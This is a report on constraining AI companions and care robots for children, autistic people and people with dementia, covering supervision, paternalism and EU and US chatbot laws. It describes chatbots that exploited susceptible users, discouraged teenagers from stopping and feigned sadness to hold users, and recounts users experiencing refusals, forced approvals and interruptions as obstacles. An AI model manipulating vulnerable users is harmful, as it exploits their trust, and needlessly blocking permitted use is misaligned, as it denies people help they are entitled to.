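Comparing each update with the original prevents small losses in performance from adding up, much as a budget limits the total change in settings. If each version were allowed to be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could make the device 10 points worse without any of them failing the test. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version.

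These are recommendations, and they cover only medical devices. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices did not use these plans between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Around the time of the 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled devices, which keep learning. The format is a useful model for robots and chatbots, but there is little experience of using it for continuous adaptation.

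### A sample specification for a reminder robot

The following specification is an untested illustration, and every number in it is invented. It is for a robot that helps a woman with dementia who lives at home, has a daughter nearby and sees a nurse once a week. The robot earns a point when she completes a task and loses a fraction of a point for each extra prompt it gives her.

| Status | What it covers | Limit |
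|---|---|---|
| May adapt freely | Volume | Within two steps of the setting she chose |
| May adapt freely | Wording | Any of 20 checked sentences |
| May adapt freely | Timing of meal and drink reminders | 5 minutes a week, and 30 minutes in total |
| Needs approval | Number of prompts | Any increase above the agreed daily number |
| Needs approval | Dropping a reminder | Only after two weeks in which she did the task unprompted |
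| Needs approval | Information | Any new sensor or new kind of fact in her profile |
| Needs approval | Software | Any new version of the model that understands her speech |
| Never adapts | Medicine | Names, doses and times come only from the current prescription |
| Never adapts | Pressure | No guilt, threats or claims about how her daughter will feel |
| Never adapts | Refusal | After two refusals, it stops prompting and tells the agreed contact |
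| Never adapts | Reward | No points for smiles, thanks or time spent with it |
| Never adapts | Control | "Stop" and the off switch always work |
| Triggers rollback | Distress | She is upset after a reminder on two days out of three |
| Triggers rollback | Prompting | It needs twice as many prompts per task as a month earlier |
| Triggers rollback | Faults | The log is missing, or shows that the robot broke a limit |

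The specification leaves open who may give approval, but it requires approval for only a few changes. A daughter who has to approve every change of volume may soon approve everything without looking. Andriella and colleagues point out that asking people to validate a robot's learning also slows that learning, and that people's feedback can be contradictory or change over time.

When something triggers rollback, the robot follows four steps:

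1. It restores the last approved volume, wording and timing.
2. It keeps the current prescription and any refusals she has made since then.
3. It stops adapting.
4. It tells the agreed contact what happened and which settings had changed beforehand.

The exception in step 2 is essential. A complete rollback could bring back reminders for a medicine that her doctor has since stopped.

The robot might discover that she accepts a drink more readily late in the evening, when she is tired and less inclined to argue. Moving the reminder later would then increase its reward, although her tiredness may only make it easier to override her preference. The budget limits the move to 30 minutes. The robot might also get a quicker response by saying that her daughter is worried, but none of the 20 sentences includes this claim, and the rule against pressure would forbid adding one that does.

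The triggers for returning a robot to its approved settings need human judgement. If a woman with dementia starts needing twice as many prompts, the robot may have adapted badly, but she may also have an infection or worsening dementia. Returning to the earlier settings would not help with either illness, so the robot also has to alert a person. A nurse should review the approved settings every few months so that the robot does not return to a level of help that no longer suits her.

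### Why "do not foster dependence" is hard to write

The sample specification omits dependence, although preventing it is one of the main reasons to limit a companion system. An instruction such as "do not foster dependence" is easy to give a language model but does not specify which reply it should choose. If a lonely teenager writes, "You're the only one I can talk to," the model could offer to listen, suggest talking to a friend or end the conversation. Any of these might reduce or increase dependence, depending on what happens in the teenager's life afterwards.

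Zhou and colleagues identify several difficulties that apply here. Words such as "helpful" and "non-manipulative" have no fixed boundary, so people who label examples for training may reasonably disagree. A reply may have consequences much later, when no one connects them with it. A measure that works as evidence can stop working once a system is trained to improve it.

Dependence can be hard to judge from a conversation, because the text may not show how the person would manage without the system. A model that tries too hard to avoid dependence could also turn away people who need help.

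Designers can replace the vague instruction with things they can measure, but each substitute captures only part of the problem.

| Substitute | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not invite dependence | Count test replies that plead with the user to stay, claim to miss them or discourage contact with people | A user can become dependent without any such reply |
| Time spent stays below a cap | Minutes per day, across all conversations | Long use can be harmless, and short use can be compulsive |
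| Wanting does not rise while enjoyment falls | Ask both questions every week | It relies on memory and honest answers |
| The user keeps or gains skills | Compare the help needed with and without the system | Some conditions get worse whatever the system does |
| The user copes with a break | Plan a day without the system and watch for distress | The test itself may upset the user |
| Other activities continue | Record changes in sleep, schoolwork and time with people | It intrudes on privacy, and other causes can produce the same changes |

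Hard limits are best placed on the system's conduct, because the developer controls it and can check it in the text of a reply. Such a limit can also be specific, for example that the chatbot must not argue for continuing if a user says they talk to it too much. This rule would have prohibited ChatGPT's reply to testers posing as worried teenagers, "You don't have to stop talking to me", which the general instruction not to encourage emotional dependence evidently did not prevent.

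But a limit on conduct may leave most of the risk in place. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants often came to want the AI more while liking it less, even with the colder versions. If the trial's figures carried over to a real service, making the AI colder would remove only about a sixth of these cases. There is no comparable estimate for children, autistic people or people with dementia.

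The measures of what happens to the user come closer to measuring dependence, but they make poor training targets. If a chatbot loses points when a user reports wanting it too much, it may learn to steer the user away from saying so. If it loses points for every minute over an hour, it may end a conversation during a crisis. It is safer to use these measures to alert a person, who can look into what is happening. If a child's sleep or schoolwork suffers, someone could talk with the child. A carer could find out whether someone with dementia is asking for the robot because it helps or because nobody else has visited.

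## Who sets the limits and who can change them

When a reminder robot needs approval before it gives more prompts, the user, a relative, a nurse and the company that runs the robot could each claim the right to decide, and they will sometimes disagree. In one well-documented arrangement in autism therapy, a professional watches the robot and can overrule it.

### How therapists supervised the DREAM robot

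The robot in the first Romanian trial came from DREAM, a European research project. It worked under supervised autonomy, in which a robot proposes or takes actions and a human supervisor can approve, correct or stop them. According to the DREAM Project's *Scientific Introduction*, the robot could operate by itself for limited periods while a psychotherapist supervised. Researchers had usually run therapy robots by remote control, which takes up the operator's whole attention. A fully autonomous robot would free the operator, but it could misread a child and act on the mistake.

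Each exchange with a child had four steps:

1. Cameras tracked the child and the toys on the table.
2. Software estimated what the child had just done, for example whether the child had copied the robot's wave, and how engaged the child was.
3. The software chose the robot's next action from a script that therapists had written, such as praise or an invitation to try again. If the child had lost interest, it could pause the script and try to win back the child's attention.
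4. A therapist sitting behind the child could reject the proposed action on a screen and pick another before the robot moved.

The software needed this check because it recognised facial expressions correctly only about 64 per cent of the time in realistic conditions. Billing and colleagues left expressions out of their public dataset because the readings were unreliable. The designers also planned an alarm for technical and ethical problems, but in the version they described in 2019, that part of the software only kept a log.

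The project had developed a way for the robot to learn from corrections. When a therapist replaced a proposed action, the software could treat the replacement as an example and propose something similar next time. In the trial, however, Billing and colleagues kept the robot's responses fixed to make the clinical results more valid, so a correction changed what the robot did at that moment but had no effect on later sessions. The trial therefore did not test how well therapists can supervise a robot that keeps learning.

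### Workload and habitual approval

Supervision takes staff time, and each session with the robot still needed two adults. Four therapists who had used the system for about six months found it useful and thought automatic detection could reduce their workload. They also wanted more accurate recognition and a simpler control screen.

If a robot learns to make fewer mistakes, its supervisor has less to correct and may start approving its proposals without looking. Suppose a robot proposes an action every 15 seconds. In a session of 32 minutes, the median length in the trial, that makes 128 proposals. The error rates here are invented:

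| | Mistaken proposals per session | Share the supervisor catches | Mistakes that reach the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early on, 5% of proposals are wrong | 6.4 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Later, 1% of proposals are wrong | 1.28 | 50% | 0.64 |

The robot has become five times as reliable, but the child is no better protected because the supervisor has come to trust it.

Habitual approval does more damage when the robot learns from its supervisor, because the software may treat silence as agreement. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that learning software generally assumes people correct a robot only when it is about to make a mistake, and can tell when a correction is needed. The paper studies robots that move towards a target, not therapy, but both assumptions could easily be false for a tired therapist. It would be safer for the software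 to learn only from actions the supervisor has actively chosen.

There is usually no therapist at home. Kiwi ran without an operator, and a parent cooking dinner cannot check an action every 15 seconds. Supervision therefore has to apply to changes in the robot's settings rather than to each action. A parent might get a weekly list of these changes, with a button to undo each one. A therapist could review the same list remotely, though it might show that a child finished ten games but not that the child cried afterwards. The user's ability to stop the robot matters more when fewer people are watching.

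### Dividing the powers

Nobody involved has both the knowledge and the independence to make every decision. Parents know their child's bad days but may also need an hour's rest. The provider, meaning the company that runs the system, can repair every copy of it but may earn more when people use it more. One way to divide the decisions is as follows:

| | Could decide alone | Should need someone else's agreement |
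|---|---|---|
| User | Stopping, refusing an activity, everyday preferences such as voice and topics | Changing medical information, such as a dose |
| Parent or carer | When a young child may use the system | Hidden monitoring, overriding a refusal, collecting new kinds of data |
| Clinician | Correcting medical information, the range of difficulty in an exercise | The goal of the therapy |
| Provider | Urgent repairs, stricter rules on what the system may say | Weaker limits, more persuasion, new uses of personal data |

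The details would vary with the user's age and abilities. A teenager should have more say than a four-year-old, for instance.

The interests of users, relatives, care staff and companies can conflict even when they all mean well. A daughter may want a robot to report every meal her father misses, while he would rather she didn't know. A nurse may judge a reminder robot by how many tablets he takes, although he may be refusing them because they make him dizzy. A company that advertises how many of its users take their tablets also has a reason to let the robot press him harder to take his. The person or company that benefits from an adaptation should therefore not be the only one to approve it.

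The conflict is harder to see when a robot trains a child to appear less autistic. Parents may hope that more eye contact will help their child fit in at school, and a therapist may have a scale that measures it, but the child may find eye contact unpleasant.

### Objections from autistic researchers

A supervisor can make sure a robot carries out a therapy properly, but the therapy may still have the wrong goal. The DREAM sessions followed applied behaviour analysis, a method that uses rewards to make desired behaviour more frequent. Autistic people have often had no part in deciding which behaviour is desirable.

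Naba Rizvi, an autistic computer scientist, and her colleagues made this criticism in a 2024 review of 142 papers about robots for autistic people. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reports that about 93.5 per cent of the papers applied the medical model, which treats autism as a disorder to cure or correct. Nearly 90 per cent did not include autistic people's input in the design, and 17.7 per cent did not include their perspectives at any stage, relying instead on people such as therapists, carers and teachers. Most studies also left out autistic adults.

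Rizvi objects in particular to robots that act as mentors and teach autistic people to behave like non-autistic people. Autistic and non-autistic people often misunderstand each other, which researchers call the double empathy problem. Most of the papers put the whole burden of solving it on the autistic person. A robot could equally teach non-autistic people to understand autistic ways of communicating, but few researchers have built one.

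The figure of 93.5 per cent partly reflects how the reviewers sorted the papers. They counted any robot for therapy, diagnosis or skills training as an example of the medical model, so the figure mainly shows what researchers build robots for, not how many of the robots harmed anyone or taught something the children did not want to learn. UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* also reports Rizvi as saying that nearly 90 per cent of researchers did not ask autistic people whether they needed the technology. That claim goes further than the review, which checked whether autistic people contributed to the design. The review's finding that they rarely did is still a serious criticism.

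Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues argue in *Love Joy + Autism Robots* (2024) that research on autism robots risks harming autistic people and lacks ways to measure the harm. They report that interventions rank second to last among autistic people's research priorities but dominate research on autism robots. To make the point, they designed an imaginary robot to treat "Neurotypical Spectrum Disorder", the supposed deficits of people who are not autistic. They then concluded that the risk of harm was too high and ended the project.

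Other studies suggest that many people accept such robots, at least in principle. *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* (Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues, 2025) found that people's intention to use one depended mainly on how useful they thought it was. They were mostly concerned about the effort of introducing it into therapy services. Autistic adults raised more concerns than the other groups, but their overall ratings were not significantly different.

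Some autistic adults want social training for themselves. *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026) describes a 90-minute online session with five autistic men aged 18 to 52. One of the researchers is also autistic. The men wanted feedback on tact, timing and even eye contact, which critics cite most often as an example of misguided training. They expected the robot to withdraw its help as they improved, and one said it "should teach us to live without it". But they wanted to set the goal of each session themselves and to practise in private.

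They also wanted the robot to disagree with them, because they thought current AI systems agree too readily to be useful practice for dealing with people. One man suggested the robot could infer his mood from the music he listened to, since many autistic people find their own feelings hard to identify. A blanket ban on inferring emotions would deny him the feature he suggested, although Zohar and colleagues warn that such inferences are still unreliable. The group was five men, so their views cannot represent those of autistic people in general, including women and children.

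Unlike an adult who asks for help with eye contact, a four-year-old in therapy has not chosen the goal and cannot abandon it. Designers could therefore forbid a children's robot to reward eye contact or sitting still for its own sake, and let it teach skills that give the child more control, such as asking for a break. Some skills are hard to classify. Teaching a child to follow another person's gaze may look like training in normal behaviour, but Baraka and colleagues cite research that links gaze-following to learning language.

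Even young children can contribute to the design. For *Co designing a social robot in a special educational needs school*, researchers held two focus groups with autistic children about what a robot should do in their school. They also consulted teachers and an autistic adult researcher.

### What people with cognitive impairments said about limits

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, examined how people with cognitive impairments experience limits in AI systems they already use. The study covers 45 people aged 60 or over. The researchers interviewed 31 of them, 22 with mild and nine with moderate impairment. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they interviewed a relative or doctor. The paper's text gives seven doctors and seven relatives, but its table lists six doctors and eight relatives.

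The interviews lasted 35 to 55 minutes. About half of the 45 people used medical question-and-answer assistants, 28 used health apps, 15 used cognitive training tools and 12 used chatbots for companionship. They met five kinds of limit:

| Limit | What users said | What carers and professionals said |
|---|---|---|
| The system avoids firm answers and refers users to a doctor | One man sometimes wanted only "a general idea", not an appointment | A doctor welcomed "I'm not sure" because she feared that AI would mislead patients |
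| Someone else has to approve a decision | One man felt that everything needed another person's approval: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity" | A doctor found it reassuring that doctors are accountable |
| The system asks questions before it answers | One woman found that she could still remember things if she took her time; one man grew tired and no longer wanted to use it | By one woman's account, her doctor wanted her to keep using her brain |
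| The system interrupts long chats or suggests other activities | Some took it in good humour, while others wanted to go on talking | A doctor thought it necessary to protect patients' relationships |
| The system gives warnings about recording and risks | One man held back what he said; another felt uneasy because he did not understand the warning | A doctor wanted privacy protection and more help within the app |

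The interruptions were meant to prevent dependence. One man, whose doctor thought he was too fond of chatting with AI, joked that there was no danger of addiction because "the robot will actually push me away". But a woman said she sometimes didn't want to stop because the chatbot felt like company, and another man found it more convenient than talking to people. The doctor who favoured interruptions worried that AI would weaken relationships that were already fragile, but the study didn't measure whether it did. Sending lonely people back to friends and family also helps only if they have friends or family to turn to.

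Several limits together could be worse than any one alone. A woman with mild impairment complained that tasks she could once do by herself now took many steps and involved other people. For her, the features meant to make the system accessible had become "big barriers".

People with mild impairment objected most. Complaints were rare among people with severe impairment, but Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that the limits suited them. These people used AI less, and carers often made the choices for them. One relative said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." Some may have been unable to recognise or express a problem. Only relatives and doctors spoke for this group, so the study cannot show what the people themselves thought. One man with moderate impairment said that the restricted information now suited him, though it would have made him angry before his condition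 worsened.

The study relies on what people remembered, not on records of their use. The interview guide also included refusals, repeated questions and requests for confirmation, which may have prompted people to talk about those limits. Meng and colleagues say they did not use the guide to sort the answers. The interviews are good evidence that the same limit can help one person and humiliate another, but they cannot show how common either reaction is.

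Meng and colleagues recommend letting users mark decisions they want to make alone, and having systems explain why other decisions need approval. They also suggest that a system could adjust its restrictions automatically when it detects fatigue or confusion. Automatic adjustment is riskier, because a system that misjudges someone's abilities could take away their choices without anyone deciding that it should.

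### Protection and paternalism

Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good without their agreement. The case for some restriction is strong when a mistake could be serious and the person may not recognise it in time. Thongbue Wongbandue, for example, died after setting out to meet a chatbot. Someone with severe dementia may act on wrong medical advice before a carer finds out.

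Disability advocates defend the "dignity of risk", the idea that disabled people should be free to take reasonable risks as other people do. Protection has drawbacks that carers may not notice, since they don't have to ask permission themselves. Rizvi and her colleagues suggest asking whether a design makes assumptions about an autistic user's autonomy that its designers would not make about anyone else.

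Some of the disagreement goes away if designers distinguish limits on the system from limits on the person. A rule that a chatbot must not claim to be human stops the company from misleading people without restricting what users can do. In the study by Meng and colleagues, an app restricted the user when it required a second person's face scan before one man could change the time of a reminder. The distinction is not always clear, because an adult may enjoy a companion that claims to have missed them, and a rule against such claims takes away something they chose.

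A limit on the person needs a stronger justification. It should depend on how much harm the decision could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the person could make it with some help. If the man's reminder was for lunch, he should have been able to move it himself. If it was for insulin, a call from a nurse might be reasonable, but asking him why he wanted the change would still be much better than scanning his face.

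### Assent and help with decisions

People who cannot make a decision alone can still take part in it. In supported decision-making, the person decides with help, such as a simpler explanation, more time or the company of someone they trust. In substitute decision-making, another person decides for them. Someone who cannot give legally valid consent can still assent, which means showing in words or behaviour that they are willing to go along with something. For example, a parent can consent to a robot for a young child, but the child's assent can change from day to day.

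In an invented case, a man with moderate dementia often refuses his evening tablet. His robot has learned to play songs from his youth first, because he then takes the tablet more readily. His daughter is delighted, and his nurse is glad that he takes the medicine. But it is unclear whether the music calms him or gets round his refusal.

The nurse should find out why he refuses before anyone decides whether to allow the music. If the tablet makes him dizzy, he needs a doctor to review the prescription, and a more persuasive robot would only hide the problem.

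If there is no medical reason, the next step is supported decision-making. The nurse could talk to him in the morning, when he is most alert, with his daughter there if he wants her. The nurse could show him the tablet, play a song and explain that the robot uses the music to help him take the tablet. If he understands this and likes the idea, the decision is his, even if he could not manage his finances or choose between two treatments. Because he may forget the conversation, the nurse should write down his answer and ask him again from time to time.

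He may be unable to decide even with this help. Someone else then has to decide, but his daughter does not automatically gain that authority by being related to him or knowing the robot's password. Who may decide depends on the law where he lives and on any arrangements he made while he still could. Similarly, a carer does not automatically have the authority to restrict an adult's phone.

Whoever decides should start from what he would have wanted. He would probably approve of the music if he always sang while doing chores, but probably not if he hated people coaxing him. When nobody knows, the decision has to be based on all his interests, including his comfort and dignity as well as the benefit of the tablet. Permission should cover only this use of music, not other kinds of persuasion by the robot, and should expire after a few weeks unless someone renews it.

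His assent still matters each evening. If he turns his head away or pushes the tablet aside, the robot should stop and tell the nurse. His acceptance is harder to interpret because the music may be producing it. To check, the nurse could have the robot play the songs at other times of day, without the tablet. If he enjoys them then but grows tense when they come before the tablet, he may have learned what they are for and dislike it. The robot should then go back to a plain reminder and play the songs only when it isn't asking him to do anything.

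## Laws and company rules

Legislators in the European Union and the United States have begun to write some limits on adaptation into law. These laws restrict exploiting a person's vulnerability, simulating a relationship, reusing what a person said earlier, and encouraging excessive use. Most of the newer rules protect only people under 18, so they do much less for an autistic adult or someone with dementia than for a child.

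| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main subject | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Applies since February 2025 | Exploiting vulnerability | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal, with no start date | Simulated relationships and memory | Users not shown to be over 18 |
| New York S9051B | Signed on 28 October 2026, starts on 1 January 2027 | Twelve "unsafe" features | Users not shown to be adults |
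| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Notices, crisis referrals and breaks | All users, with extra duties towards known minors |
| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Risk assessments and independent audits | Children |

### Exploiting a person's vulnerability

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits selling or using an AI system if three conditions are met:

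- The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of that person or someone in that group.
- The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Because the effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it never meant to target anyone. This matters for systems that learn, since the simulated therapy chatbot learned on its own which users were susceptible. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, add that the harm may build up over time. They also use a definition of disability that includes long-term mental and intellectual impairments.

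The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what earlier sections described. Suppose a robot learns that a woman with dementia agrees to purchases when she is tired, and sells her hundreds of euros' worth of useless supplements. That plausibly meets all three conditions. If it only offers her a drink when she is tired, like the reminder robot described earlier, she suffers no significant harm. A teenager who loses sleep over an AI companion for months falls in between, and a regulator would have to show that the system caused the lost sleep.

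The list of vulnerabilities also omits credulity, yet some of the "gameable" users in the therapy experiment were simply credulous. Another of the Act's bans might cover them. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led work on the Act, describes this ban to Tech Policy Press as covering "purposefully manipulative techniques" that distort behaviour and cause significant harm. Apart from these bans, the Act holds many chatbots only to basic transparency duties. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble".

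### Simulating a relationship

#### The proposed EU KIDS Act

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç noted in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* that the EU had no law specifically about AI companions. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* followed on 17 September. According to *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, the public could comment until 26 November, and the Commission will pass a summary of the comments to the European Parliament and the Council. Both can still change the text.

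Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would also have to assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Small and very small companies would be exempt from the later monitoring, although dependence may take months to appear.

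Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply by default unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. Children under 13 could use these chatbots only if a parent enabled and controlled access. Galissaire contrasts this with social media, where the proposal generally bars under-13s from holding accounts. She questions the reliance on parents, since 42 per cent of parents in the French survey said they received no support in helping their children with generative AI.

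Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines already recommended that platforms not switch on AI features automatically for minors or entice minors to use them. The guidelines are not binding, but the KIDS Act would make similar rules compulsory for chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games.

The proposal would allow a child to become attached to a companion bot, return to it and find comfort in it, provided its design was not likely to make the child dependent. Roeingh's examples of unacceptable design include a bot that acts upset when the child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable. Such behaviour is fairly easy to recognise in a transcript. A bot that is merely warm, agreeable and always available is harder to judge, and a 10-year-old may react to it differently from a 17-year-old. The provider would still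 have to predict the effect before release.

#### New York's twelve features

New York's law restricts what a chatbot does in the conversation, whether or not anyone becomes dependent, so no one has to predict dependence to apply it. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that has a written or spoken natural-language interface and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The company does not have to market the system as a friend, so ChatGPT is as likely to be covered as a companion app is.

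| Subject | What the system must not do with a protected user |
|---|---|
| Claims about itself | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Relationship | Imply a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals; flatter; raise the user's emotions unprompted; use any similar feature that the attorney general adds by regulation |
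| Memory | Use certain personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Harmful content | Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce sexually explicit material |
| Engagement | Optimise engagement in a way that overrides its own safety guardrails |

An operator may provide these features to a user only after checking their age by an approved method and finding that they are not a minor. Everyone else gets the restricted version. The operator may accept a user's own statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must then delete the information they collected, unless another law requires them to keep it.

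The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, efficiency improvements, research assistance or technical assistance, if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts a business's internal systems. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and other remedies, such as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

The definition does not exclude robots. ELLA, the storytelling robot, would probably be covered if a company sold it in New York, because a language model writes its follow-up questions. Asking a child how a story made them feel could then count as an unprompted question about emotions. Kiwi probably would not be covered, because people wrote its lines in advance. But Kiwi told children that it was stranded far from home and needed their help, which is a stronger emotional appeal than anything reported from ELLA.

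The memo from the sponsor of New York's law, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the users talking, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). Jim Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country", as ABC News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). His group is hardly neutral, since it helped Gonzalez develop the bill, as the New York State Senate announced when she introduced it.

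#### California's two laws

California's SB 243 regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but it does not prohibit most simulated relationships. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They also need a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable measures to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue.

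Brinsa writes that SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, as well as risk assessments and independent audits. ABC News reports that developers must also show how they tried to eliminate the risks to children.

After something goes wrong, a company in California can therefore point to its tests and precautions, while in New York a good process may not help if the chatbot told a 12-year-old that it loved her. California's approach is more lenient toward isolated mistakes, which no current safeguard on a language model can fully prevent. It also leaves more room for a company to document a weak precaution and call it reasonable.

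### The dispute over memory

Both the KIDS Act proposal and the New York law restrict persistent memory, but they differ in what a system may still use.

| | KIDS Act proposal | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions | Health, well-being and personal matters that the system learned from the user |
| When the restriction starts | In the next conversation | In the next session, or after 12 hours if that comes first |
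| Exception for safety | Yes | No |

New York's twelve-hour limit matters only when a single session lasts longer than that. If a girl mentions her parents' divorce at breakfast and opens a new session an hour later, the chatbot may not use what she told it. The law does not define a session, so a company might try to treat a whole day's messages as one. Brinsa notes that the law restricts using the information rather than storing it.

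#### The argument for forgetting

According to Roeingh, a recital of the KIDS Act justifies restricting persistent memory on the grounds that it lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory can also make an AI companion seem more like a friend who knows the child, for example when it asks about yesterday's quarrel.

The privacy argument for forgetting is stronger than the claim about friendship. A company cannot leak, sell or misuse personal information it doesn't store, though New York's law does not require deletion. In the month-long trial of companion AI described earlier, memory mostly had no detectable effect on attachment, so forgetting may weaken the bond only a little. Forgetting could still reduce flattery, since stored profiles made several models more likely to side with the user.

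#### The argument for remembering

A system that forgets what users told it can put them in danger. Roeingh gives the example of a child who discloses suicidal thoughts one evening. If the system has no record of this the next day, it may treat an ambiguous message from the child as harmless. The European proposal would address this by letting systems reuse earlier information where safety requires it.

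New York's law has no such exception. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. Brinsa reports that the Forum is concerned the law may bar the chatbot from using what the child said earlier to warn them. The chatbot could still point out that the bar contains peanuts, or ask whether the child has any allergies. But a young child may not think to answer, and an autistic child with little speech may not be able to.

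A company may be able to avoid the problem by getting the information from somebody else. The New York restriction covers what the system acquired "from the user", so it would arguably not apply to an allergy that a parent enters in a separate account. This would work for facts that parents know, such as allergies, medicines and a fear of loud noises, but not for suicidal thoughts that a teenager has mentioned only to the chatbot.

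#### How wide a safety exception should be

A broad safety exception could make the rule ineffective. Almost anything a lonely child confides might turn out to matter for safety, including quarrels, sleep and what other children said at school. A company could justify keeping all of it by claiming to watch for warning signs.

A designer could avoid this by keeping a separate safety record, limited to a few kinds of fact, such as allergies and disclosures of self-harm. The system would check the record before giving a warning or a crisis referral, but the part that makes conversation would have no access to it. A chatbot could then take yesterday's disclosure into account without opening with "I've been worrying about you". Such a record would fit the European exception well. In New York, even this limited use appears to break the rule when the information came from the child. The attorney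 general can issue regulations to implement the law, but may not be able to add an exception that the legislature left out.

The rules also affect ordinary teaching. A language-model tutor's estimate of a child's reading level is an analysis from earlier interactions, so under the European proposal the tutor would "by default" have to start again in each conversation. That wording suggests that someone could switch memory back on. In New York, a reading level may not count as a "matter personal to the user", but a child's frustration with reading probably would. An autistic child who needs the same routine each time would be worse off with a tutor that forgets it.

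### Encouraging excessive use

Legislators have done less about engagement in chatbots than in social media. Article 9 of the KIDS Act proposal would ban social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive use by minors. Galissaire lists autoplay, endless feeds, notifications that pull minors back and rewards for returning regularly among its targets. Article 9 does not cover chatbots. For those, the proposal relies on the ban on features likely to create dependency.

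New York's restriction on optimising engagement applies only when the optimisation overrides a chatbot's own safety guardrails, so its strength depends on which guardrails the company has chosen. If a company has no guardrail against pleading with a child to stay, the restriction adds little protection, although the ban on emotional appeals would probably apply.

SB 243 requires that known minors be reminded at least every three hours during continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It does not require any such reminder for a child who talks for two and a half hours every evening.

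None of these provisions directly restricts the reward used in training. Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, although training can produce the empathic and agreeable behaviour that makes a bot feel like a friend. New York's list also concerns what reaches the user. A company could therefore keep training on children's approval, as long as it filtered out the forbidden results before users saw them. The experiments on simulated users suggest this is difficult, because a model trained on approval tends to develop new behaviour that the filter misses. A rule against using minors' ratings, return visits or time spent as a reward would address the cause, and a regulator could check compliance against training records.

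### Duties in other American states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them but predates New York's adoption of S9051B, so it counts that state's older, milder 2025 law. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

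| Duty | States among the twelve |
|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is talking with AI | All |
| Prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human | Washington for every user; several others for minors only |
| Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | All |
| Escalate when the signs are repeated or severe | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon |
| Give minors extra protection, generally against sexual content, manipulation and features that maximise engagement | All except New York and Rhode Island |
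| Estimate users' ages | Colorado; Georgia in some circumstances |
| Stop the chatbot from posing as a mental health professional | Several |

Most of the laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over time, but five cover anything that simulates human conversation, which would include many more educational tools.

Connecticut's approach is the strictest in one respect, because it bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues contrast this with the usual duty to take reasonable measures. Since almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if a user presses it enough, much will depend on what courts consider foreseeable.

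Oregon law requires an additional response, based on clinical practice, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. A system can recognise this repetition within one conversation without persistent memory, but to recognise it across conversations, it must store some information from the earlier ones.

### Vagueness and free speech

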